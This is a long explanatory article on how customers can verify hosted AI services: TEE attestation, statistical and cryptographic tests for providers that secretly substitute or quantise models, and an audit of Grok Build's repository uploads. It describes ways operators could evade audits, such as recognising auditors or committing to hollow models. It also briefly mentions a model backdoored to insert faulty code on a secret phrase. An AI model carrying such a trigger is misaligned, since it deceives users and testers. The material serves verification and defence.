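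The attack on NEAR AI, a competing provider, was different because NEAR AI's TEE was working. Between 6 and 8 November, an intruder combined a weakness in open-source model-serving software with a bug in NEAR AI's own code and ran malicious code inside the TEE. The measurement records what the hardware loaded at startup, so it would have looked correct before, during and after the break-in. Teemoon, a small company, had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. In August it noted that the vulnerable controls had no password, but it missed the two steps the intruder used.

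Public code and attestations let volunteers find the weak points and let Miller trace afterwards who had seen what. But Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, and of no bug bounty that covers the providers. A customer could reasonably ask any provider to pay for an audit and a bug bounty.

### Whoever holds the machine

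In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers defeated the protections of TEEs from both Intel and AMD. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, which is consistent with their published documents. This leaves a problem for hosted AI, because an operator with its own data centre has physical access to every server in it, and the customer is trying not to rely on the operator's word.

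Someone who extracts the signing key from a single chip can also use it to sign false statements about servers that don't exist. The WhatsApp client originally accepted statements from any genuine AMD chip, wherever it was, and Trail of Bits rated this high severity. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in the log, much as Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues had recommended, so a key from any other chip is no longer enough.

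Apple relies partly on inspection. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, fits a switch that detects tampering, and checks the machine again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), a report involving the accountants Ernst & Young, covers Apple's controls over this kind of preparation for the year to April 2026. Customers have to trust these procedures and the people who carry them out, because a chip's signature cannot confirm them.

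Apple had to extend this approach in June 2026, when it began running some of its Private Cloud Compute work on Google's servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system. For any component that could leak users' data, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so defeating one maker's protection isn't enough to forge the whole attestation. Apple also says it subjects the host's software to the same inspection as the software inside the TEE, rather than relying on the TEE alone. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software to allow this inspection.

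Apple announced the arrangement before it was complete, with the full set of protections due over the summer. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that it couldn't make of Apple. If the protections hold, Google has no readable data to hand over, though it does have the machines.

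Some attacks need no physical access. In a side-channel attack, for example, a program can sometimes infer secrets from how another program on the same computer uses shared memory. Meta notes that AMD also puts certain attacks of this type out of scope, and says that careful software design can deal with them.

Customers must also trust chip makers not to deliberately sign false statements. Bednar doubts that Intel would risk its reputation to help a small AI company cheat. That argument is convincing for companies like Venice or Phala, but much less so when a government could compel a chip maker to cooperate. Attestation therefore protects best against remote intruders, curious employees and accidental software changes, and much less well against an operator or state willing to open up the machines.

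### Which large services offered this by late 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models, with evidence from four large vendors. Fifteen already had commercial technology in production by September 2026. Ansari's top rating means only that the underlying technology is on sale, and the paper finds none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself. The announcements up to December give a more concrete picture:

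| Service | Status | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Introduced in 2024, extended to Google's servers in 2026 | Owners of supported Apple devices |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Introduced in November 2025 | Users of certain phone features |
| Meta's Private Processing | In WhatsApp, with a private chatbot mode announced in May 2026 | WhatsApp users, in stages |
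| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Available since 16 September 2026 | Business customers |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Early test announced on 25 November 2026 | A small group of business customers |

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, returns an attestation report with every answer. The company registers the expected measurements with a service run by Intel, which compares them with the server's measurements when the server starts. Kerner found it unclear whether the full verification happens once at startup or for every request. Tinfoil deliberately avoids outside attestation services and has the customer's own software compare the measurements. Cohere also plans to publish all of its serving code so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or export data. Until then, customers can verify that the server runs the program Cohere approved, but they can't read that program to see what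 it does with their prompts.

OpenAI's test uses the same general method. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". It also reports that OpenAI has given no date for a general release. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) adds that OpenAI hasn't set a price. The test doesn't cover the consumer version of ChatGPT, so users of that version still can't check what its servers run.

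Anthropic took a different approach in September. According to 凤凰网科技, its new scheme for businesses stores each customer's data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, and sends the customer any alerts from its automatic monitoring. This gives customers more control over stored data, but it doesn't let them verify which program processes a prompt on Anthropic's servers.

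## Checking which model answers

Attestation can prove that a server runs a particular inference engine, but the same engine can load a different model. On the Venice route that Bednar tested, the measurement did not cover the model weights. An operator can therefore publish all its platform code, run exactly that code, and still answer with a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways an operator can serve something other than the model it advertises. The operator can switch to a smaller or older model, perhaps only when its servers are busy. It can quantise the advertised model, which means storing the weights with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, to cut the memory they use to a half or a quarter. It can also skip some of the model's layers, ignore the start of a long conversation or allow less reasoning. Some of these cost-saving measures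 are legitimate if the operator discloses them. Other alterations may not save money. For example, extra training could make a model favour a sponsor's products without changing its speed or price.

### What tests of real providers found

Open-weight models are the easiest to test, because anyone can download the weights and compare a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) made this comparison in summer 2024 for four Llama models at 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a model). At 11 of them, the distribution of answers differed from that of Meta's released weights.

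The test sends the same prompts to the provider and to the trusted copy, and collects several answers from each. It then compares how similar the answers are within each set and across the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, the two figures should differ only by chance. With an average of only 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference.

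But a different distribution doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a similar comparison for three small models. For Llama, the test flagged the providers Nebius and Novita in 96.2% and 98.8% of trials, but flagged the researchers' own copy on another type of GPU in only 9.4%. However, the researchers traced a mismatch at Hugging Face, another provider, to an interface that left out the space at the start of each answer. So the 2024 result shows that endpoints often behaved differently from the reference model, but not that the providers of those 11 endpoints were cheating.

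Providers offering a model under the same name can deliver quite different services, even when they run the right weights. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. Of the 29 providers in their sample, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Listed prices tended to stay close to the developer's, but speed, maximum conversation length and error handling varied much more. A customer who sends a long document, for example, may get a worse answer from one provider because that provider accepts less text. Li and colleagues don't claim that all the providers served identical weights.

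### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

An operator that wants to avoid notice can swap the model for only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this case. The tester needs the advertised model's weights but receives only text from the provider. The test works as follows:

1. Send 200 different prompts and keep one answer to each.
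2. Run each answer through the trusted copy and calculate how surprising the copy finds it. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave it.
3. Convert the total into a score: *z* = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation.
4. Choose the one temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero.
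5. Count the answers that still score above 3, and compare the count with a threshold.

Suppose an answer has a total surprisal of 52, and the copy's predicted total is 40 with a standard deviation of 3. The answer's score is (52 − 40) ÷ 3 = 4, so it counts.

Step 4 deals with legitimate differences between providers. Most of these differences shift every answer in roughly the same way, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain odd at any temperature. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chose the strictest limit that kept false alarms to about 5% in all of them. Some configurations penalized repeated words, because one model's developer does this on its own service, which would otherwise have failed the test.

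The table gives the probability of detecting a 10% substitution for customers who had paid for Qwen3.8-27B:

| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Provider's normal settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

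The 0% detection rate is the most worrying result, because an older version of the same model is an obvious choice for an operator that wants to cut costs unnoticed. Sending 400 requests didn't help, and even a 25% substitution raised the rate to only 7%. Both Qwen3.6-27B rows use the same older model, so the difference between them presumably comes from how the two platforms ran it.

The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across the 26 endpoints classed as honest. The researchers classified the endpoints by documentation, stated precision and a short check of whether they obeyed the temperature setting. Nobody had verified the weights, so the false-alarm figures depend on those providers telling the truth. When adjusted to tolerate the same honest configurations, the two earlier tests detected none of the 10% substitutions using 200 requests.

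A full test costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU, so a customer could run it every day. Customers of ChatGPT or Claude can't use it because they have no copy of the weights to compare with.

### Running the same request again

If the operator's service always gave the same answer to the same request, a tester with the weights could repeat the request and compare the answers. Two things normally make the answers vary. The first is that the engine deliberately picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives. Recording the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, solves that problem.

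The other cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel units, and the grouping can change with the type of chip or with how many other customers' requests it is handling. The resulting differences in the total are usually tiny. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the engine picks, and the rest of the output may then differ.

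Deterministic inference removes these differences by fixing the random seed and forcing the engine to do its arithmetic in the same order every time. This can make inference much slower. Song reports that the software library behind Verde, a system for settling disputes about a computation, slows full-precision inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%.

Other methods accept small rounding differences. In TOPLOC, the operator sends a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. The tester then runs the finished text through the trusted copy in one pass, which is faster than generating it again, and checks whether the values are close enough. DiFR, which can use a shared random seed, distinguished 4-bit models from the advertised versions almost perfectly. But all these methods require the tester to have the weights and the complete prompt, including any hidden system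 prompt, so they suit a company that hosts open-weight models and publishes its prompts.

### A server that hashes the weights it loads

A TEE can do the comparison when the tester has no copy of the weights. The operator runs an open-source server inside the TEE, like the one in *Attestable Audit*, and the server adds the hash of the weights to the signed statement. Customers can compare that hash with one calculated from their own download if the model is open-weight. If the weights are secret, customers can at least confirm that the file hasn't changed since an earlier statement.

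Model files are large, so hashing one from beginning to end is slow. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, split the data into chunks, hash the chunks in parallel on the GPU and then hash the list of results. Any change to a chunk or to the order of the chunks changes the final hash.

A reviewer of this kind of server should check three things in its code:

- The server must hash the copy in protected memory. If it hashes a file on disk and reads the file again later, the operator can replace the file in between.
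- The server must not quantise the weights after hashing them, or it must report that it does. Otherwise the hash of a 16-bit model could accompany answers from a 4-bit one.
- The hash must cover any add-on weights from later training, as well as the system prompt and the settings for choosing tokens.

In measurements Song cites, protecting an Nvidia H100 GPU this way reduced its throughput by 15.4% when it handled one request at a time, but by only 2.9% when it handled 64 at once. The bigger obstacle is that some operators use other chips. *IMMACULATE* argues that those operators, including Google and Amazon, would need a costly redesign.

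Many customers also reach a model through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which chooses among providers and writes the record of its own choices. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, put the part of the gateway that chooses providers inside a TEE. The customer sends rules with each request, such as to use provider B only if provider A times out. The TEE enforces the rules and signs a record of the route. In controlled tests with one request at a time, this added less than half a millisecond of delay in 95% of cases. But the record covers only the route to the provider, so it can prove that the gateway asked provider A for a certain model but not that A used it.

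Customers who pay an operator to fine-tune a secret model have no published hash to check the result against. AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, extends the checks back to the training. It starts from the published hash of the base model, and the operator commits to hashes of the training state at regular points. The customer later picks some stretches of the training, and a TEE on an ordinary processor repeats them and compares the results. AFTUNE made training a 14-billion-parameter model 11% to 28% slower, depending on the size of the stretches.

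AFTUNE can check answers in the same way, but Jin and colleagues found that in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, ordinary rounding errors were so large that an operator could hide deliberate changes to the model's internal values among them. They conclude that checking answers needs at least 32-bit numbers. Those take twice the memory, so an operator that now serves its model in 16 bits would pay much more to run it.

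### Proofs for secret weights

Cryptography can let people check which model answered while its weights stay secret. The operator first publishes a commitment, a hash that ties it to one model without revealing the model. In principle, it can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from that model while revealing nothing else.

Proving every answer has been far too slow. Song reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, needed 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on a data-centre GPU. Such systems also prove the output of a simplified model that uses only whole numbers, which isn't quite what the operator runs. The two proposals below keep the operator's normal arithmetic and check only samples.

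In IMMACULATE, the operator commits to a full-precision version of its model before the service opens. With every answer, it sends a commitment to the logits, the scores from which the engine picked each token. An auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer and identifies itself only after receiving the answer. The operator must then prove how far its logits were from those of the committed model at each step. For this proof, the operator runs the committed model on the tokens of the original answer, so one early difference can't distort the later comparisons.

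The auditor measures the distance between two sets of probabilities by adding up the differences and halving the total. If the server gave "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, and the committed model gives 60% and 40%, the distance is (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.1. For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 in 0.017% of steps under honest 16-bit inference. It did so in 1.7% of steps when the researchers quantised the model to 8 bits, and in 11% when they replaced it with an 8-billion-parameter model.

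The auditor flags an answer when too many of its steps have a large distance. With a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms, one check caught a smaller model 42% to 99% of the time, but 8-bit quantisation only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time. The researchers extrapolated a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 from a few thousand honest answers, none of which their method flagged.

Auditors can make up for weak individual checks by doing more of them. If an operator substitutes 1% of requests and each check is perfectly reliable, the probability that 300 independent random checks catch at least one is:

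1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If a check recognises a substituted answer only some of the time, its chance of catching the operator is the share of requests that get substituted answers multiplied by the detection rate. For example, if the operator substitutes 1% of answers and the detection rate is 42%, each check has a 0.42% chance of catching the operator.

| Requests substituted | Detection rate per substituted answer | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
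|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 42% | 712 |
| 1% | 1.3% | About 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |

The number of checks doesn't depend on how many requests the service handles, so auditing takes up a smaller share of a larger service's work. *IMMACULATE* suggests about 3,000 checks a day. Recording the logits lowered throughput by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but the operator would need proofs for very few answers.

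These calculations fail if the operator can recognise the auditor, because it can then use the real model only for the auditor's requests. An auditor that reveals itself after an answer can hardly reuse the account, and 3,000 new accounts a day would be hard to disguise. Random checks also protect a single target poorly. If an operator alters the model for one journalist's 50 requests among millions, the auditor will almost certainly miss them, so the journalist would need to request proofs herself.

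*IMMACULATE* also assumes that the operator only wants to save money or overcharge, and that it cheats on at least 10% of requests. It does not cover an operator willing to spend extra to deceive somebody. The paper describes the method as working without trusted hardware, but the prototype's proofs came from a TEE on an Intel processor. Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust Intel but would require much more computation.

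Song's **FlashProve-Next** is designed to let any customer check an individual answer on an ordinary computer. The operator commits to the weights in the exact format it uses, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. While the model answers, the software records intermediate values without changing the calculation. A separate program then commits to this record and proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct within normal rounding error. The proof hides the weights, the prompts and the model's private reasoning.

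The standard version makes 315 random checks: 105 on the processing of the input, 105 on the computation behind the output, and 105 on the choice of tokens. The output needs separate checks because, when a request has a long document and a short answer, most of the computation goes into processing the input. In Song's example, with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, generating the answer is only about 5% of the work, so an operator could generate the whole answer with a cheaper model and still do about 95% of the work with the correct one.

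By default, an operator fails only if at least half of the computation or the tokens in one of these groups is wrong. If exactly half is wrong, the probability that all 105 checks miss it is 0.5¹⁰⁵. So many checks are needed because the record determines which pieces the proof must cover, so a cheating operator could keep generating new records until it got a lucky selection. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be about 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the proving work.

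Song tested 13 kinds of cheating on a small model, including quantisation to 4 bits, skipped layers and a changed system prompt, and the verifier rejected all of them. It accepted the honest answer. The cost, however, is still very high:

- For a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 153 checks, a proof took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as the answer. A customer could verify it in 11 seconds.
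- Proving just 1% of all answers would therefore roughly double the operator's computing.
- The largest model with a proof of a complete answer had 4 billion parameters, and that proof used only six checks.
- Recording the intermediate values reduced the throughput of the 4-billion-parameter model by 1% to 13%.

Some ways of cheating also remain. An operator could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer, but it would need to keep both models in memory and would save less than half the cost. In long conversations, it could skip text the model was giving little weight. Song estimates that an operator that knew exactly which parts to skip could save 19% to 37% of the computation at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, even with an extra safeguard. A more contrived trick, which blanks out the model's memory of the prompt partway through, could save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt.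 Song leaves this trick out of scope because it makes sense only as an attack on the proof system, and hasn't measured how badly it would damage the answers.

Neither system is ready for a large commercial model. *IMMACULATE* is closer, because an operator could start recording logits with little overhead, but it needs an auditor whom the operator can't recognise.

### What a matching model identity leaves open

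A commitment ties an operator to a model, but the operator chooses which one. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which an operator commits to a model that looks large but has many weights set to zero or to simple patterns. The operator can then do far less work than its customers are paying for, and every proof is still valid. A commitment is therefore useful only if someone has examined the committed model, or if its developer has published the same hash.

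Publishing the weights doesn't fully establish which model is answering either. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Audrey Tang (2026) describes being invited to help release the For You code on GitHub. Tang writes that releasing the weights alone could have led to fraud and "would not even pin which system was released". The same weights can behave differently with another system prompt, number format or set of filters. Tang adds that today's "Model 4.5" and tomorrow's might be different models under the same name.

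Tang proposes that every deployed version have a hash in its model name, and that outsiders be able to replay its answers with deterministic inference. Developers would run their safety tests inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which would record the complete transcripts and the hash of every input. They would then deposit the tested version with a third party and release it on a schedule set in advance.

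The hash will be most useful if it has separate parts for the weights and for everything else. Operators edit prompts often, and a single hash for the whole system would change each time without showing whether the model had changed. Song's design separates the two, so an operator can update a hidden prompt without committing to the weights again. A hash of the weights alone would not have revealed the changes to settings and prompts that made Claude Code worse in 2026.

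A matching hash shows that customers are using the version someone tested, but not that it is accurate, fair or safe. Those judgments depend on the tests, which can cover only a small share of the requests a model will receive. If someone had trained the model to insert faulty code in response to a secret phrase, its hash would still match, and the recorded test results would probably look normal unless a tester used the phrase.

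## Checking what happens to users' data

A platform can run the published program and the advertised model and still send copies of a user's data somewhere the user doesn't expect. The best-documented recent case is Grok Build, the coding agent from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and also uses the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI.

### What Grok Build uploaded

Grok Build is a command-line program that reads and edits the files in a project folder, much as Codex and Claude Code do. Its source was still private in early July 2026. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) describes how they found out what version 0.2.93 was sending. They routed the program's traffic through mitmproxy, a tool that sits between a program and the internet, and set the computer to accept mitmproxy's certificate. This let mitmproxy decrypt each request, save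 a copy and pass it on.

The captures showed two main channels. One carried the conversation with the model, including the contents of any file the agent had opened. Every hosted coding agent needs a channel like this. The other sent data to a Google Cloud storage area named grok-code-session-traces.

To test the storage channel, cereblab planted a file with a unique marker in a real project and prompted the agent, "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." Grok Build uploaded a git bundle, a single file that holds a whole repository and its history. cereblab unpacked the captured bundle and found all 47 files, including the planted one with its marker intact. The same test on an unrelated project gave the same result.

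A separate run showed the scale. On a 12 GB repository of random files, the storage channel moved 5.10 GiB before cereblab stopped the capture, while the model channel moved 192 KB:

5,476,083,317 bytes ÷ 196,705 bytes ≈ 27,800

cereblab hadn't recorded the prompt for this run, but 192 KB is far too little to hold the files, so the model can't have read them. Uploads also continued after xAI's servers had started refusing model requests because the account had used up its free quota.

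The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) points out that the upload used a channel separate from the model's, so the capture doesn't show that the model disobeyed its instructions, though many people thought it did. Telling a model to leave files alone has no effect on the ordinary code around it.

When cereblab ran the marked-file test with the "Improve the model" setting off, xAI still received the whole repository. The setting controlled whether xAI could train on the data, not whether xAI collected it. In another test, the agent read a file of fake passwords. The passwords reached xAI unredacted through the model channel and were also put in an archive meant for storage.

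cereblab is careful about what the captures don't prove. They don't show that xAI trained on the code, and cereblab didn't test files that developers had told git to ignore. The worst reports came from other people. A commenter called wetlink found 339 queued uploads in the program's logs, some of them from a session in which the "project" was the user's entire home folder. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who reported losing SSH keys, a password manager database and personal photos in the same way.

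### xAI's account and its response

cereblab published on 12 July, and the next day the uploads stopped. The Hacker News (2026) reports that cereblab ran the same version six more times without seeing a single storage upload. The program hadn't changed, but xAI's server was now sending it the setting "disable_codebase_upload: true". This is a server-side flag, a setting on the operator's servers that changes what software does without changing its code. A separate analysis found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99, so xAI could have switched it back on without an update.

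Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*, which quotes The Register, gives the fullest version of xAI's account. xAI said it had retained data by default during the early beta, except for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement. It said all users had always been able to disable uploads and that it had respected their choice. It also said it had turned off default retention on 12 July and was deleting the coding data it had kept. Musk promised that everything users had uploaded would be "completely and utterly deleted".

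The claim about user choice is partly right. cereblab found no setting that stopped the uploads, but wetlink found one in a configuration file that blocked whole-repository uploads even when wetlink tried to force them through. Developers who knew about that file could have opted out, but the visible privacy setting would not have stopped the uploads. xAI also pointed users to a command, /privacy, but cereblab tested it and found that it controls how long xAI keeps data, not what the program sends.

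xAI did not explain why it had collected whole repositories by default. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) lists other things that remained unclear, including how many users were affected, whether anyone had accessed the data and how customers could verify the deletion. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, no independent audit had confirmed it. Developers couldn't wait for one, because any password in the uploaded files might already have leaked. They had to replace even passwords they had long since deleted from a project, since the uploaded history still contained them.

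### What readers learned from the published code

On 15 July xAI published Grok Build's source under the Apache 2.0 licence. Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust and used Claude Code to search them. He found the agent's system prompts and remnants of the upload code. One file could still send data to a Google Cloud storage area, but the function for uploading a session now always returned an error. The Stochastic Parrot later searched a released version and found no mention of git bundles or of the flag that had stopped the uploads.

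Developers who distrusted xAI could also build their own copy. In *Grok Build is open source*, a discussion skp1995 started on a programmers' forum, one reply listed eight modified versions. One removed xAI's usage tracking and blocked its automatic updates. Building and using that version protects against unwanted uploads, although the files the agent opens must still go to the model provider the user chooses.

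Readers couldn't answer most of the questions raised by the scandal from the published code. The repository began with a single commit, so they couldn't see when the uploads had started or what earlier versions had collected. They also couldn't confirm that data had been deleted, because deletion takes place on servers that the client's code doesn't control.

Readers also couldn't confirm that the code matched the program people were installing. The project's README, SpaceXAI's *Grok Build TUI*, offers ready-made programs for download and says that xAI periodically copies the source from its internal repository. A file called SOURCE_REV lists the internal commit behind each copy. Schmalbach (2026) rightly calls this useful provenance in *Grok Build Is Open Source, but xAI Won’t Take Your Patches*, but outsiders can't open the internal repository to check the reference, and a commit number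 doesn't prove which source a download was built from.

At first, the version numbers didn't help to match the public code with the program users ran. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026) records that the public code was labelled 0.1.220-alpha.4 until 16 July, when xAI updated the label to 0.2.101. The program that cereblab had tested several days earlier was already at 0.2.93. Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, quotes the engineer Elliot Arledge, who got more than 190 errors when he tried to compile the project's tests. After he fixed them, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. The compilation errors were in the tests and not necessarily in the program, but they suggest that nobody had tried the public copy before releasing it.

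The upload was found by capturing traffic, without any source code. Gergely argues that a secret upload function would be visible in an open client such as Codex. That is probably true of something as conspicuous as packaging an entire repository, if somebody looks for it. But a reader couldn't have learned from the source alone whether xAI's server was switching the function on for a given user. Captured traffic shows that directly, but only for the recorded session.

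The July code also became an unreliable guide to the program's behaviour within weeks. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026), on the 4 September release, describes changes to "turn-end trace uploads", which the program sends after the agent finishes a turn. When the program runs a single task unattended, it now allows at least about 150 seconds for pending uploads before it exits. These uploads may be legitimate, since SpaceXSI's *Security* page says that users see a screen asking them to let xAI retain data. However, the release notes don't list what a trace contains, so a cautious user would have to capture the traffic again to find out.

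### The same test on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini

cereblab also compared Grok Build with its main rivals. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini sent none in an idle test, but its usage quota ran out before it could finish a realistic task.

The Stochastic Parrot repeated the comparison in October with newer versions of all three tools. It ran each tool three times, with markers planted in four places, and found no markers or git bundles in any request. The largest upload unrelated to the model was about 400 KB of Codex usage statistics, which contained the names of the statistics but no file contents. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run site that used one prompt on one computer with default settings, so its result is tentative until others check it. All three tools still send the files they open to a remote model.

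Three runs without an upload also can't rule out occasional uploads. If a tool uploaded the repository in one session out of ten, chosen at random, three runs would miss it 73% of the time (0.9³). As with random checks for a substituted model, a tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one upload.

Server-side flags make this worse, because an operator can turn uploads on for some accounts and not others. A tester could then run the tool a thousand times on an unaffected account and see no uploads, so it is better to spread the runs over several accounts, subscription types and countries.

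### Tracing the data through a platform

The same approach works for other hosted platforms, with one addition. cereblab could follow the data only as far as xAI's servers, and much of what users worry about happens after that. An auditor can list every place where the platform copies data, find each one in the code, test with marked data, look for remote flags, and then check retention, subcontractors and legal orders. The evidence that can settle a question changes along the way:

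| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| What places could hold a copy? | Client and server code together; a contract has to name any place outside both |
| What leaves the user's machine? | Client code, if it matches the installed program; a traffic capture, for the sessions it covers |
| Can the operator change this remotely? | Client code, for which flags exist; attested server code, for their values, if the measurement covers the settings |
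| What does the server write to logs or storage? | Server code, with attestation that the server runs it |
| When does the operator delete it? | Attested server code, for automatic deletion inside the protected system; a contract, for backups and everything else |
| What do subcontractors keep? | A contract, unless the subcontractor offers attestation too |
| Who can legally demand the data? | The law and the contract, though attestation can show that the operator holds nothing readable |

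The list of copies should include places that users rarely think of. Grok Build first saved its snapshots in a queue on the user's disk, where they could grow to tens of gigabytes. It also sent usage events to Mixpanel, an analytics company. Servers usually also hold copies in error reports, backups and search indexes. Gergely notes that the code editor Cursor indexes a project on the user's machine and sends its servers only embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the code for searching. Embeddings belong on the list too, because they are derived from the user's code.

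To find these places in the code, the auditor searches for every function that opens a network connection or writes a file, then traces back to see what data can reach it. This resembles the backwards tracing that Bekavac and Mayer used on X's feed, but it starts where data is sent or saved. Error handling deserves particular attention because programmers often log a failed request in full to diagnose it. If a destination appears in the traffic but not in the published code, the auditor can't trace it any further, and the operator should have to explain it.

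In the marked-data test, the auditor plants a different marker in each of five places: the prompt, a file the agent opens, one it doesn't open, a password file, and a file deleted from the project but still in its history. The auditor then records everything the machine sends and searches for each marker, after unpacking any archives because a plain text search would miss a marker inside a compressed file.

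Recording the whole machine's traffic is important. cereblab first measured a single process, saw less than 1 MB of traffic, and concluded that the large uploads were failing. That measurement missed a separate upload process and some transfers that went straight to Google, and cereblab retracted the conclusion after capturing the traffic properly. If a program encrypts data before sending it, a search for markers will fail even in a full capture, but the volume may still reveal the upload, as it did with the 12 GB repository.

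Once data reaches the server, a tester can only plant something that an intruder or employee might use. HD Moore found problems at several AI providers this way, when somebody tried to use fake secrets he had planted. If nobody had tried, that wouldn't have shown that the data was safe.

The auditor looks for remote flags by reading the settings that the server sends to the client and checking which settings take precedence when they conflict. In Grok Build, according to wetlink, environment variables (settings that a user's session passes to programs) overrode the configuration file, which overrode the server's settings. wetlink first reported that two privacy settings did nothing, then realised that leftover environment variables had overridden them during the test. Updates can change the order of precedence, so the auditor needs to repeat the test after each one. A buyer can reduce the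 problem by requiring that the operator never use a remote flag to collect more data without the user's consent.

### Retention, subcontractors and legal orders

xAI's documentation, as updated on 10 October 2026, says that it stores requests from developers' own applications for 30 days and then deletes them automatically. For customers with zero data retention, it says it never writes prompts or answers to disk. Every response to them carries a label, "true" or "false", showing whether zero retention is active. The label is a handy check that an administrator hasn't forgotten to turn the option on. But xAI's server writes the label, so it is no more proof of deletion than the documentation is.

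Retention terms can also change after a customer has signed up. Axios reports that when Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began storing data from those models for 30 days for safety work, even though several business customers had zero-retention agreements. A customer that depends on zero retention should ask whether its agreement covers future models.

The change also affected companies that build on Anthropic's models. Zed's *AI Privacy* page explains that Zed, a code editor, doesn't keep prompts by default and has agreements under which its model providers don't either. The exception is models that a provider has designated for safety retention, including some of Anthropic's. An auditor can't tell from Zed's code how long Anthropic keeps a prompt, so the only evidence is the contract between the two companies, to which Zed's customers aren't a party.

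A court can override all of these promises. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of conversations users had deleted. The order remained in force until September. OpenAI said the order didn't apply to customers on its Enterprise plan or to developers with zero-retention agreements. Code that deleted conversations on schedule would have accurately reflected OpenAI's practice in April but been misleading by June. The best protection is for the operator never to hold a readable copy, and Apple and others attempt this with TEEs.

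### CORDE: disclosing data on the record

Keeping everything inside a TEE isn't always practical. An agent that searches the web has to send its query to a search engine, and operators want some information for safety monitoring and for diagnosing faults. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, propose a rule for these cases, which they call "confine or declare". User data stays inside the TEE unless the service first records what it is about to disclose, to whom and why, in a log that the user can inspect. Their system, CORDE, published in November, applies the rule as follows:

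1. Before sending any data, the user's software checks the attestation of the AI service. It also checks which log the service is tied to.
2. When the agent needs to send something out, the service prepares a declaration with the user's identity, the exact contents, the recipient and the reason.
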